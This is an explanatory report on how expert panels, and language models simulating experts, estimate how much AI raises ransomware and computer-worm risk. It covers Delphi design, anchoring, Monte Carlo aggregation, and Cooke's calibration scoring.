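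The experts can agree more closely on probabilities than on quantities without knowing more about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 100%. If the baseline for some step is 60% and two experts both expect AI to help, their answers can't be more than 40 points apart, however little they know. The number of criminal groups has no such cap, so one expert can expect 12 and another 200.

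The team also checked whether experts were more uncertain when they disagreed with their colleagues. For each answer, it measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. The rank correlation between the two is the expert's "coherence to consensus". An expert scores 1 if her widest range goes with her answer furthest from the group's average, her second-widest with the second-furthest, and so on. She scores about 0 if the width of her ranges is unrelated to her distance from the group.

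The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts evidently widened their ranges when their answers were far from the others', and at least one hardly did. A low score is a reason to look again at someone's answers, but it can't show that the answers are wrong. The only expert who understands how ransomware gangs recruit may have good reason to give a narrow range far from everyone else's. The score also ignores the fourth part of the question, which is how sure the expert is of the range. An expert who is 95% sure of a wide range and one who is 60% sure of a narrow range may be equally uncertain, but the score treats the first as less confident.

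Two experts' answers suggest that the questionnaire was hard to follow. One gave a number three times lower than the baseline printed with the question, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this person overlooked the baseline. Another gave identical estimates for all five levels of AI ability. Either expert may have had a reason, but on a panel of nine, one mistaken answer can noticeably shift the average.

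### What the design may have done to the answers

Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background information until after the first round, because experts anchor on it, staying too close to a number they have seen. SaferAI instead supplied the baseline at the start, which makes sense when the subject is uplift. If one expert privately assumed a baseline of 10% and another assumed 40%, an answer of 45% from both would imply an uplift of 35 percentage points for the first and 5 for the second.

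But any error in a supplied baseline carries over into every answer. If the true baseline in the pilot was 10% rather than 25%, an expert who said 38% because she thought AI would add 13 points should have said 23%. If she instead thought AI would make success about one and a half times as likely, she should have said 15%. Organisers can't correct her answer afterwards unless they know which way she reasoned. Group B's final answers on the first two tasks all lay between 25.5% and 30%, which could reflect either anchoring or a belief that AI would provide little uplift. Giving half of a panel a baseline of 15% and the other half 35% would show how much the baseline affects the answers.

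Anchoring may also affect the specialists who reviewed the baselines. Murray and colleagues falsified three probabilities in a scenario, and one reviewer spotted all three. For one step, the team had changed its own estimate from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. That is much closer to the original, but the false number may have pulled his estimate up a little. The team had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, and reviewers without that warning may look less hard.

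The experts also selected themselves. Only about one in five of those SaferAI approached for the December study took part. People who think AI uplift is important may be more willing to spend several weeks estimating it, which would push the answers up. Specialists busy with real attacks may be more likely to decline, and nobody knows what they would have said. Sending one or two of the questions to the 34 people who didn't take part would have given some idea of the difference. The pool of experts is also small, and three of the pilot's named participants co-wrote the December study, so the second study isn't a fully independent check on the first.

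Broader questions make larger panels possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, collected ratings of 24 kinds of AI risk from 272 experts. SaferAI's questions require knowledge of both AI and ransomware, so few people could answer them, and fewer would be willing to answer 50 of them twice.

Fatigue is a likely problem at that length. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and their timetable of two to six weeks is for at most 20 to 30 questions in all. SaferAI spread the work out and omitted attack steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Even so, Lorenz and Fritz found that the experts had left 13% of the spaces for written reasons blank. The experts may have been tired, or they may have had nothing to add to what they wrote one line earlier.

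The benchmarks are probably a bigger source of error than any of this. The pilot matched coding puzzles with a coding step, but for every factor the December study used Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. An expert therefore had to judge how many more gangs would take up ransomware if AI could solve a certain puzzle. In the 2026 post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI reports that some experts considered the benchmark task irrelevant to the attack step. The team says its reliance on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of the approach.

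The choice of benchmark may also have changed the answers. Estimates of uplift rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is closer to what attackers do, or because the five tasks SaferAI picked from it cover a wider range of difficulty. In the second case, the steeper rise would come from the choice of tasks.

A commenter on the post suggested instead showing experts the actual AI model, describing what it can do, and asking how much harm it will cause in a year. Experts could then allow for things that a list of narrow questions leaves out, such as companies spending more on defence once attacks increase. The commenter also distrusted agreement on narrow questions, arguing that if experts agree on each factor but would disagree about the total, the disagreement is hidden in the organisers' own risk model.

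SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. It added that experts often interpret even these differently, and that with a broad question each might have a different scenario in mind. In the pilot, two people misread a question about a single step, which supports SaferAI's point. But the commenter's worry is also sound, and a panel could address it with little extra effort by also giving an overall figure, which the organisers could compare with the total from their risk model. SaferAI would like to try both approaches but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

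### Language models as simulated experts

Because human experts are scarce, SaferAI used them for only one of its nine risk models. For the other eight, the uplift estimates come from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the team instructed to answer as five invented specialists. The team used a single round because a second round had not improved the estimates, and one human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

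To test this method, the team also ran it on the ransomware scenario that the nine humans had worked on. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound when the risk model multiplies the factors, so the increase in total risk calculated from the humans' estimates could be more than ten times as large as the one calculated from the simulated experts' estimates.

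The 6% figure can overstate how closely the two panels agree. Both start from the same printed baseline, so their answers will look similar even if they disagree considerably about what AI adds. Suppose the baseline for some step is 70%, the humans say 80% with AI, and the simulated experts say 77%. The two answers differ by less than 4%, but the simulated experts expect 30% less uplift than the humans, 7 points instead of 10.

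The simulated experts' lower figures for quantities aren't necessarily mistakes. According to Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts doubted that a model which had mastered Cybench would be very useful to criminals, because Cybench contains only capture-the-flag tasks. The human members of Group B had made the same argument. The published prompts include warnings that the language model has been overconfident in the past and that AI errors make an attack more likely to fail. If the human experts didn't get the same warnings, some of the gap may come from the prompts.

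More strangely, the simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task. This is inconsistent with the rules of the exercise, under which a model that can solve a task can also solve all the easier ones. The language model may have given more weight to each task's relevance than to its place in the ranking, or the ranking may have been wrong.

The humans' answers rose smoothly, but they had seen all the tasks together and could tell which answer was supposed to be higher. Some participants in the pilot reported being tempted to raise their answers a little with every task. The smooth rise is therefore weak evidence that the humans judged each level well.

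In two of the eight scenarios without human estimates, the simulated experts' answers implied that attacks would do less harm with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI. Their reasons included the trouble that unreliable tools cause skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause, since the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average harm estimate. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

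### What agreement with humans proves

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's December study. They reason that nobody can check an uplift estimate against the truth, but that a reliable method should do well on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. A method that fails these tests can be ruled out, but Lorenz and Fritz accept that passing them doesn't prove a method is right about uplift.

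For questions with known answers, a simulated panel predicted AI agents' scores on three cyber benchmarks. Each score was hidden in turn, and the panel predicted it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both models from 2025, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. The panel's ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

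When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels had evidently relied on knowing which AI models are stronger than others. That knowledge is useful, but it concerns capability and doesn't show that the same panels can judge how many more companies a ransomware gang would break into with AI's help.

They also repeated both SaferAI studies. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed by 16.6 points. The simulated panel therefore agreed with only one of the groups. In earlier experiments, SaferAI's own simulated experts had resembled the more cautious humans. Different simulated panels can apparently match either side of the argument, so a match doesn't help to decide which side is right.

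In the repeat of the December study, the simulated panels' probability estimates were again close to the humans'. How close their quantity estimates came depended on the language model used. The table gives the median second-round answers for the most capable AI.

| Quantity | Baseline | Nine humans | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
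| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Both simulated panels had the same evidence and the same five invented specialists, and both mentioned similar limits on growth, such as law enforcement. Yet one panel's median implies about 8,000 attempts a year and the other's nearly 160,000. Researchers using only GPT-5.1 would have reported good agreement with humans, while those using only Claude Opus 4.1 would have reported a failure.

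In these two studies and a third, on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, simulated and human panels agreed most on estimates close to known values, where a panel is least needed. Their estimates diverged as they extrapolated.

The simulated specialists add little variety. In the December scenario, different specialists on the same language model differed by 2.4 points on average before seeing one another's answers and by 0.5 points afterwards. Answers from the same specialist on two different language models still differed by 4.4 points afterwards. Five simulated specialists on one model are therefore more like one person asked five times than a panel of five. Their close agreement is no reassurance, and adding a second language model would be a better check than adding a sixth specialist.

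Humans and language models may also make the same mistakes, because both have learned from the same threat reports. Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Simulated panels have proved more useful for finding faults in the questions. In its worksheet, SaferAI stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000, then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. A literal reading gives 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from that figure. SaferAI meant the average among victims who pay, which is how the human panel understood the question.

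The second round made this worse. One simulated expert on Claude Opus 4.1 had read the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the weakest AI. After a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, it cut its answer to $275,000, saying it was an outlier. The same could happen in a human discussion if most of the group had misunderstood the question, and averaging the second answers would not reveal the problem. In this case, the written reasoning revealed it. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. Their GPT-5.1 run of the whole December questionnaire had taken 11 minutes and cost about $11, so organisers could easily test a draft on simulated experts before asking human experts for weeks of their time.

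## How separate answers are combined into one risk figure

After the second round of its ransomware study, SaferAI had 1,800 numbers, four from each of nine experts for each of 50 estimates. A company deciding whether to release an AI model wants far fewer. Murray and colleagues aim for claims such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", partly because people can later compare them with events. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, reviewers know that something needs fixing. But combining 1,800 numbers into one requires several decisions, and some of them can change the result more than any single expert does.

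The calculation starts from the formula for expected harm: attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. They assume that the whole attack fails if any step fails, so:

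chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given success at step 1) × P(step 3, given success at step 2) × …

If an attack requires five steps and each works 70% of the time, the attack succeeds 17% of the time. If AI raises each step to 80%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. A ten-point improvement in each step nearly doubles the overall chance of success.

When a questionnaire asks how likely an attack step is to succeed given that the earlier steps succeeded, experts can easily overlook the condition. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, so an expert who ignores the condition implies a 25% chance of completing two steps. The true rate is 41%, because most groups that pass the first step are skilled and will probably pass the second. An expert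 who applies the condition answers 82% for the second step, and 50% × 82% is 41%. Over ten such steps, the true rate is 17%, but answering 50% every time implies a rate of 0.1%.

Experts can also count the same help twice. If AI writes malware that antivirus programs miss, an expert might raise both the chance of evading defences and the chance of running the malware. Murray and colleagues therefore sometimes drop evasion as a separate step and count its effect within the other steps. When either of two techniques is enough and the attacker can try both, they calculate the chance that at least one works as P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), so 30% and 40% give 58%. This assumes the techniques succeed or fail independently, but a well-defended company may well block both.

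### From a range to a curve

Before multiplying anything, SaferAI turns each expert's four numbers into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of criminal groups it uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched between a lower end *a* and an upper end *b*. If the peak is at *m*, the mean is:

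mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert's best guess is 20 groups, and her range is 10 to 100. If she were certain of the range, the curve would run from 10 to 100 and its mean would be 32. If she is only about 80% sure, the curve has to widen until about 80% of it lies between 10 and 100. A curve from roughly 0 to 200 does this, and its mean is 47. Her best guess is still 20, but the mean used in the risk calculation is more than twice that.

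A small chance of very many groups should raise the average, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the top of the range, where experts have the least evidence. Every 60 groups added to the upper end raise the mean by 10.

The same formula helps explain how SaferAI's simulated experts could imply that AI reduces harm in some scenarios. Suppose the baseline curve runs from 10 to 200 with its peak at 20, so its mean is 48. A simulated expert estimates that AI raises the peak to 30, but gives a narrow range that puts the ends of the curve at 15 and 60. The mean then falls by a third, to 33, even though the peak has risen by half.

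### Drawing from one expert at a time

Combining the curves exactly would be difficult, so SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each curve, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results form a new curve for the yearly harm.

In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's curves. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes none of the four factors and another thinks it doubles all of them. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a multiple of 1 in half the runs and 16 in the other half, for an average of 8.5. If the computer instead picked an expert separately for each factor, most runs would combine the answers in ways that neither expert believes. The average would fall to about 5, and only one run in 16 would give a multiple of 16.

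SaferAI's method keeps each expert's overall view intact but treats the factors within one expert's answers as independent. An expert who overestimates how useful AI is to criminals has probably done so for several factors. Independent draws let a high value for one factor offset a low value for another, so the final range will probably be too narrow.

That range describes uncertainty about the average yearly harm and doesn't show how much harm varies from year to year. If an attack that costs $10 billion has a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but no year costs $1 billion. Murray and colleagues accept that some decision-makers would rather know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. They also suggest modelling rare disasters separately, because experts find these hard to judge by intuition.

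### How small errors grow

SaferAI's ransomware scenario multiplies ten factors together, so if an expert sets each one 20% too high, the result is 6.2 times what it should be (1.2^10). A reviewer might not object to any of the ten answers, because few people could say with confidence that there are 20 criminal groups rather than 24.

Errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose a model multiplies four factors, and each estimate is equally likely to be double the true value or half of it. If the errors are independent, they cancel completely in six of the 16 possible combinations, leave the result off by a factor of 4 in eight, and leave it off by a factor of 16 in two. The typical error is therefore a factor of about 4. If all four errors have the same cause, the estimates are all too high or all too low, and the result is always off by a factor of 16.

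For AI uplift, the second case seems closer to the truth. SaferAI's pilot panel was divided over how useful a puzzle-solving model is to real criminals. Someone who misjudges this will probably also be wrong about how many people take up ransomware, how often they attack and how often they succeed.

### Mean or median

Suppose eight experts say that AI will double the harm and a ninth says it will multiply it by 100. A headline could report the mean, which is about 13, the median, which is 2, or the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and is about 3.

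Because SaferAI's simulation picks each expert equally often, its mean behaves like the ordinary average, and the ninth expert accounts for 11 of the 13. Giving her that much influence is reasonable if she may have noticed something the others missed. An insurer who thinks she has a one-in-nine chance of being right should plan for the mean. If she misread the question, the median is much better. Misreadings are common enough on these panels that organisers should read an outlier's reasons before choosing a formula. If organisers had records of the experts' past accuracy, they could also give more weight to those with better records.

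In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, at least three quarters of the simulated runs based on the human experts' estimates came out below the mean total risk. The technical report compares means, while SaferAI's forum post about the same scenario plots medians, so the two could give readers different impressions of the same answers.

### A worm study that asked for the parts and the total

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI, an AI governance non-profit, estimated how much more damage worms would do if AI made them easier to build. They looked only at worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. The main precedents are WannaCry and NotPetya, which they think cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. Both appeared in 2017, within two months of a leak of hacking tools from America's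 National Security Agency.

Halstead and Righetti define "elite exploits" as tools that work against widely used software, need no action by the victim, and give the attacker a high level of control. The study's central assumption, "Elite Exploit Uplift", is that a trial at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Respondents also had to assume that the AI had no safeguards and anyone could download it, so the damage figures don't apply to a model protected by filters and account checks.

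The survey invited 33 people and paid them about $700 each on average. Thirteen superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions) and eight cybersecurity experts answered in the first wave, in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and only four experts answered in the second, in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents didn't see each other's answers or have a chance to discuss them.

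The risk model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to teams of 1,000 state-level hackers. For each class, Halstead and Righetti multiply the chance that its members are able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them is willing. If *p* is the result for a class, then:

chance of at least one attack in a year = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying the chance of at least one major attack in a year by the damage such an attack would cause gives the expected yearly damage from the first attack. This figure leaves out later attacks because the first might lead to better defences or inspire copycats. Monte Carlo simulation puts the expected damage added by Elite Exploit Uplift at roughly $1–10 billion a year. Within each group of estimators, the top of the 90% range is between 10 and 100 times the bottom.

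The table gives median estimates for a world without further AI progress, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters. The respondents' figures come from the second wave, so the expert medians are based on four people's estimates.

| Class of attacker | At least one is willing | Able to write an elite exploit within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Lone professional | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
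| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

All three groups agree that lone hackers are willing but unable, and that the largest state teams are able. They also agree that writing the exploit is much harder than the rest of the work. They disagree most about whether each of the three more capable classes contains a willing attacker. For the class of ten-person teams, the authors put that chance at 4% and the superforecasters put it at 90%. Individual experts also disagreed widely about some abilities. For teams of 100 state-level hackers, some put the chance of writing an elite exploit at 1–5% and several others put it above 50%.

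Halstead and Righetti nevertheless find broad agreement on the size of the risk. As a rough check, multiplying the medians, including a separate set for the ability to do the other work, gives a yearly chance of a major worm of about 4% from the authors' figures, 26% from the superforecasters' and 38% from the experts'. For comparison, two such attacks between 2009 and 2025 imply about 13% a year. In the experts' figures, most of the risk comes from the largest state teams, while in the superforecasters' figures it comes mainly from the two middle classes. Totals of the same order of magnitude can therefore reflect opposite views about which attackers pose the most risk.

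The dollar figures also agree more closely than the opinions behind them. The authors, not the respondents, set the damage from an attack at $1–150 billion. They used that range for both the experts' and superforecasters' calculations, so those two groups could not disagree about it. Where the evidence on an attacker's ability was ambiguous, the authors moved their own estimates roughly into line with the survey, which was sensible but means their results are no longer an independent check on it.

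Halstead and Righetti make a simplification that probably causes them to underestimate the added risk. They assume that everyone in a class has the same ability, so they treat an estimate that 25% of lone hackers can write the exploit as a 25% chance that all of them can. But the respondents think there are 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, and a 99% chance that at least one is willing suggests that several are. If five are willing and each has an independent 25% chance of being able, the chance that at least one can write the exploit is 76%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, the number of attackers perhaps should have been a separate factor.

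### What the same respondents said about the total

In the first wave, respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. The table gives the median answers for 2026. Its first row is calculated from the published increases.

| Direct estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
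| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

These answers all rise by a factor of three to five, so they look consistent as multiples, but in dollars they don't fit the risk model well. The experts' direct answers imply that AI adds $52 billion a year and the superforecasters' imply $23 billion, compared with $1–10 billion from the model. Part of the gap arises because the model counts only the first major attack.

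The direct answers also conflict. Halstead and Righetti calculate an expected baseline damage of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' 12% chance and a damage range of $10–100 billion, but the experts' answers about all worms give $15 billion. Smaller worms could in principle account for the difference, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to do most of the damage. They call the higher baseline figures implausible and give them less weight.

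The form of the question may explain much of this. Respondents gave a probability for each band of damage, and the calculation multiplied each probability by the damage in that band. The median expert gave a 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, and a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Damage in the second band is 10,000 times larger, so despite its low probability it adds nearly 50 times as much to the total, or about $5 billion if counted at its midpoint. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but in this band the difference changes the total by more than the historical average of about $1 billion a year. Respondents could correct the calculated total, but they may have had no better sense of that total than of the tiny probabilities.

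### Splitting the question or asking for the total

The GovAI survey asked experts about the total, which is what the commenter under SaferAI's forum post wanted. The commenter's main objection to multiplying factors was that the factors affect one another. If attacks become very profitable, for instance, many more people will attempt them, and the easiest victims will run out. A fixed formula can't allow for this, however good the individual estimates are. The commenter thought most of the uncertainty came from such effects, so better answers to narrow questions wouldn't improve the total much.

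Krys, who replied for SaferAI, was fairly confident that people answer narrow questions better, but unsure whether those answers stay reliable when combined. He supported the first point with the experts' own preference for narrow questions and a standard textbook that cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which splitting a question improved the answers. He conceded that the studies were old and might not apply. To combine the answers, SaferAI could link the factors with copulas, functions that make separate quantities rise and fall together, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link. Bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out.

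SaferAI also divides the increase in risk among the factors, in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's multiplier. If AI multiplies the number of groups by 1.2, attempts per group by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.4, attempts account for 44% of the increase, success for 36% and groups for 20%. A defender could use this breakdown even if the total were off by a factor of five, provided that the errors weren't all in one factor.

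Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that splitting a question sometimes makes estimates more accurate. But they also cite a larger set of studies, from econometrics and forecasting, in which simple models generally match or beat complex ones, especially when data are sparse. Two reasons they give apply directly here. A model with more factors is more likely to contain related ones, which amplifies its errors, and it gives researchers more choices that outsiders can't easily examine.

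Data on cyberattacks are sparse, so this evidence favours short chains. The GovAI model uses 16 inputs, or 21 if the two kinds of ability count separately, but it never multiplies more than four of them together, so an error about hobbyists can't distort the figure for state teams. SaferAI's model multiplies ten, and an error in any of them changes the whole result by the same proportion. Splitting a question seems most useful when someone has real data on a part, such as average ransom payments, or could run an experiment on it, because splitting one guess into five guesses mostly adds chances to make the same mistake.

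When the same people give both separate estimates and a total, a match between the formula's result and their total shows that their beliefs are consistent and that the formula doesn't badly distort them. It is little evidence that the beliefs are true. Someone who thinks elite exploits are the only thing holding back worms will estimate large increases in both ability and total damage, even if that belief is wrong. People can also make the answers match by multiplying their own estimates before giving a total. In the GovAI survey, everyone had also read the same 16-page briefing, an earlier version of the report without the authors' probabilities, which may have encouraged the shared view that exploits are the bottleneck.

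Organisers could remove one of these problems by randomly assigning people to estimate either the parts or the total. No one could then adjust one answer to fit the other, although both groups would still have read the same briefing and threat reports. Organisers would learn more if the two estimates differed than if they matched. Disagreement between experts can't explain the gap between $2.4 billion and $15 billion, because both figures come from the same group in the same wave. The gap gives organisers a specific reason to check what those experts meant by a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar worm.

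## How experts' calibration is measured, and how security experts have scored

SaferAI's simulation picks each of its nine experts equally often. That makes sense if all nine judge their own uncertainty about equally well, or if nobody can tell who does it better. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for identifying which experts do it better, called the classical model. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels that had used the method, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanoes.

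### Scoring an expert on known answers

Alongside the questions they care about, the organisers ask seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, meaning that she sees a 5% chance that the true answer is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. If she is calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between her 5th and 50th, 45% between her 50th and 95th, and 5% above her 95th.

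Suppose she answers ten seed questions and her 90% ranges catch only five of the true answers. A calibrated expert would catch five or fewer with a probability of about 0.0016, or once in 600 attempts. This count ignores where the answers fell, so Cooke's score uses all four intervals. If *s* stands for the observed shares, *p* for the expected ones and *N* for the number of seed questions, then:

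relative information *I* = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

statistical accuracy = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2*N* × *I*

*I* is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as the difference between them increases. For a calibrated expert, 2*N* × *I* roughly follows the chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for how much counts differ from their expected values by chance. The score is therefore the probability that a calibrated expert's shares would differ from the expected ones by at least this much.

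If two of ten answers fell below the expert's ranges, three in the lower part, two in the upper part and three above them, *I* is 0.53. Multiplying by 20 gives 10.6, which corresponds to a score of 0.014. The table gives the scores for this and other patterns of ten answers.

| Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.83 |
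| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.0006 |

The fifth-row expert's ranges contained every answer, but her middle estimate was always too high. An expert like her on an uplift panel would consistently overestimate uplift. The test is otherwise fairly lenient, since an expert whose 90% ranges contain only six answers out of ten can still pass at 0.05, the pass mark analysts often use.

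Small differences between scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of two experts with identical ranges on ten questions. One expert's median was exactly right four times. The formula counts an exact hit as falling in the lower part of the range, so she scored 0.39 and her less precise colleague scored 0.83. The chi-squared approximation is also poor with only ten questions.

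### From scores to weights

An expert could capture nearly every true answer by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. The organisers take the span of everyone's answers to a question, usually add 10% at each end, and measure how much more concentrated an expert's distribution is than a flat one over that span. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. The score hardly depends on the true answer, so an overconfident expert can easily get a high one.

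An expert whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off gets zero weight. Any other expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy times her information score. Suppose one expert scores 0.83 for accuracy and 1 for information, and the expert who caught five answers scores 0.014 and 2. Their products are 0.83 and 0.028, so the first gets 97% of the weight even though the second gave much more concentrated answers. The organisers try different cut-offs and keep the one whose weighted combination does best on the seed questions.

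The model averages the experts' whole distributions, because averaging their percentiles can produce a range that none of them believes. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6. SaferAI's simulation avoids this mistake because each run uses one expert's curves. The team could adopt Cooke's weights just by changing how often the simulation picks each expert.

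### How experts in other fields have scored

Most experts fail the calibration test by scoring below 0.05. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in panels before 2006 did so. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report a similar result for 49 later panels. Only 133 of 516 experts passed, whereas about 490 would have passed if all of them had been calibrated. Within a panel, the best expert's score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst's.

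Combining experts' estimates greatly improves calibration. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combinations from 74 panels, a third of them equally weighted, and only 6.7% of the combinations scored below 0.05. Overconfident experts often put their narrow ranges in different places, so the average of their distributions is wide enough to include the true answer. This is a strong reason to prefer a panel to a single practitioner, though combining fails when all the experts are wrong in the same direction. On one panel about how radioactive particles settle out of the air in dry weather, 13 of the 14 true answers lay above the median of the equally weighted combination, which scored 0.001.

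The case for unequal weights is weaker but still good. In Cooke and Goossens' 45 panels, scored by multiplying accuracy by information, the weighted combination beat both equal weights and the best expert in 27 cases. In 15 others, it was identical to the best expert because that person received all the weight. Equal weights came first once, and the best expert came first twice. But the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the results, which favours the weighted combination.

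Cooke and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions that hadn't been used to set the weights. For a panel with ten seed questions, they calculated weights from eight and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 later panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about one in five million.

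Performance weights won because they produced narrower distributions. On the held-out questions, their mean statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A company that mainly wants to avoid bad surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights, which gave wider and slightly better calibrated distributions.

The researchers also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times, so that each simulated expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better than their colleagues at judging uncertainty, at least across questions within the same study.

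### Objections to weighting by score

The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one version of the held-out test. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which 13 of the 16 seed questions the researchers used. Cooke and colleagues accept that this test supports the method in general but can't validate a particular set of weights.

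Many analysts are also uneasy about giving some experts no weight. Cooke and Goossens reply that a zero weight doesn't mean an expert's knowledge is worthless, because other panel members have usually contributed the same knowledge. That is plausible for a panel of volcanologists, but on an uplift panel, one member may know malware and another may know how gangs recruit. Dropping either could remove the only informed opinion on several factors.

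A more basic doubt is whether seed questions predict performance on the questions that matter, which usually have no known answers. Cooke and Goossens describe one case where the answers later became known. Five employees of a Dutch property investor estimated city rent indices as seed questions and the rents of the firm's own buildings as the real questions. After a year, the team could score them on both sets together. The best of three portfolio managers scored 0.33, while two risk analysts scored 0.004 and 0.00006. The analyst with the lowest score had also given the most concentrated, and so most confident, answers of the five. Five people are too few to prove much, but working as a risk analyst evidently didn't guarantee good calibration.

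Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research validating it. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that some specialists reject it. They also note that weighting experts equally often does well when the goal is a good central estimate rather than a good range, so an uplift panel that will publish only one best guess has less to gain from the method. The work required is also a practical obstacle, since most of the Delft studies took one to three person-months.

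### How security experts have scored

One panel in the Delft collection covered information security. Its thirteen experts answered ten seed questions. Their equally weighted combination scored above 0.7 for statistical accuracy, and the performance-weighted combination scored about the same with a more concentrated distribution. The best individual expert scored 0.31. As a group, the experts gave ranges that matched the facts very well, as far as ten questions can show.

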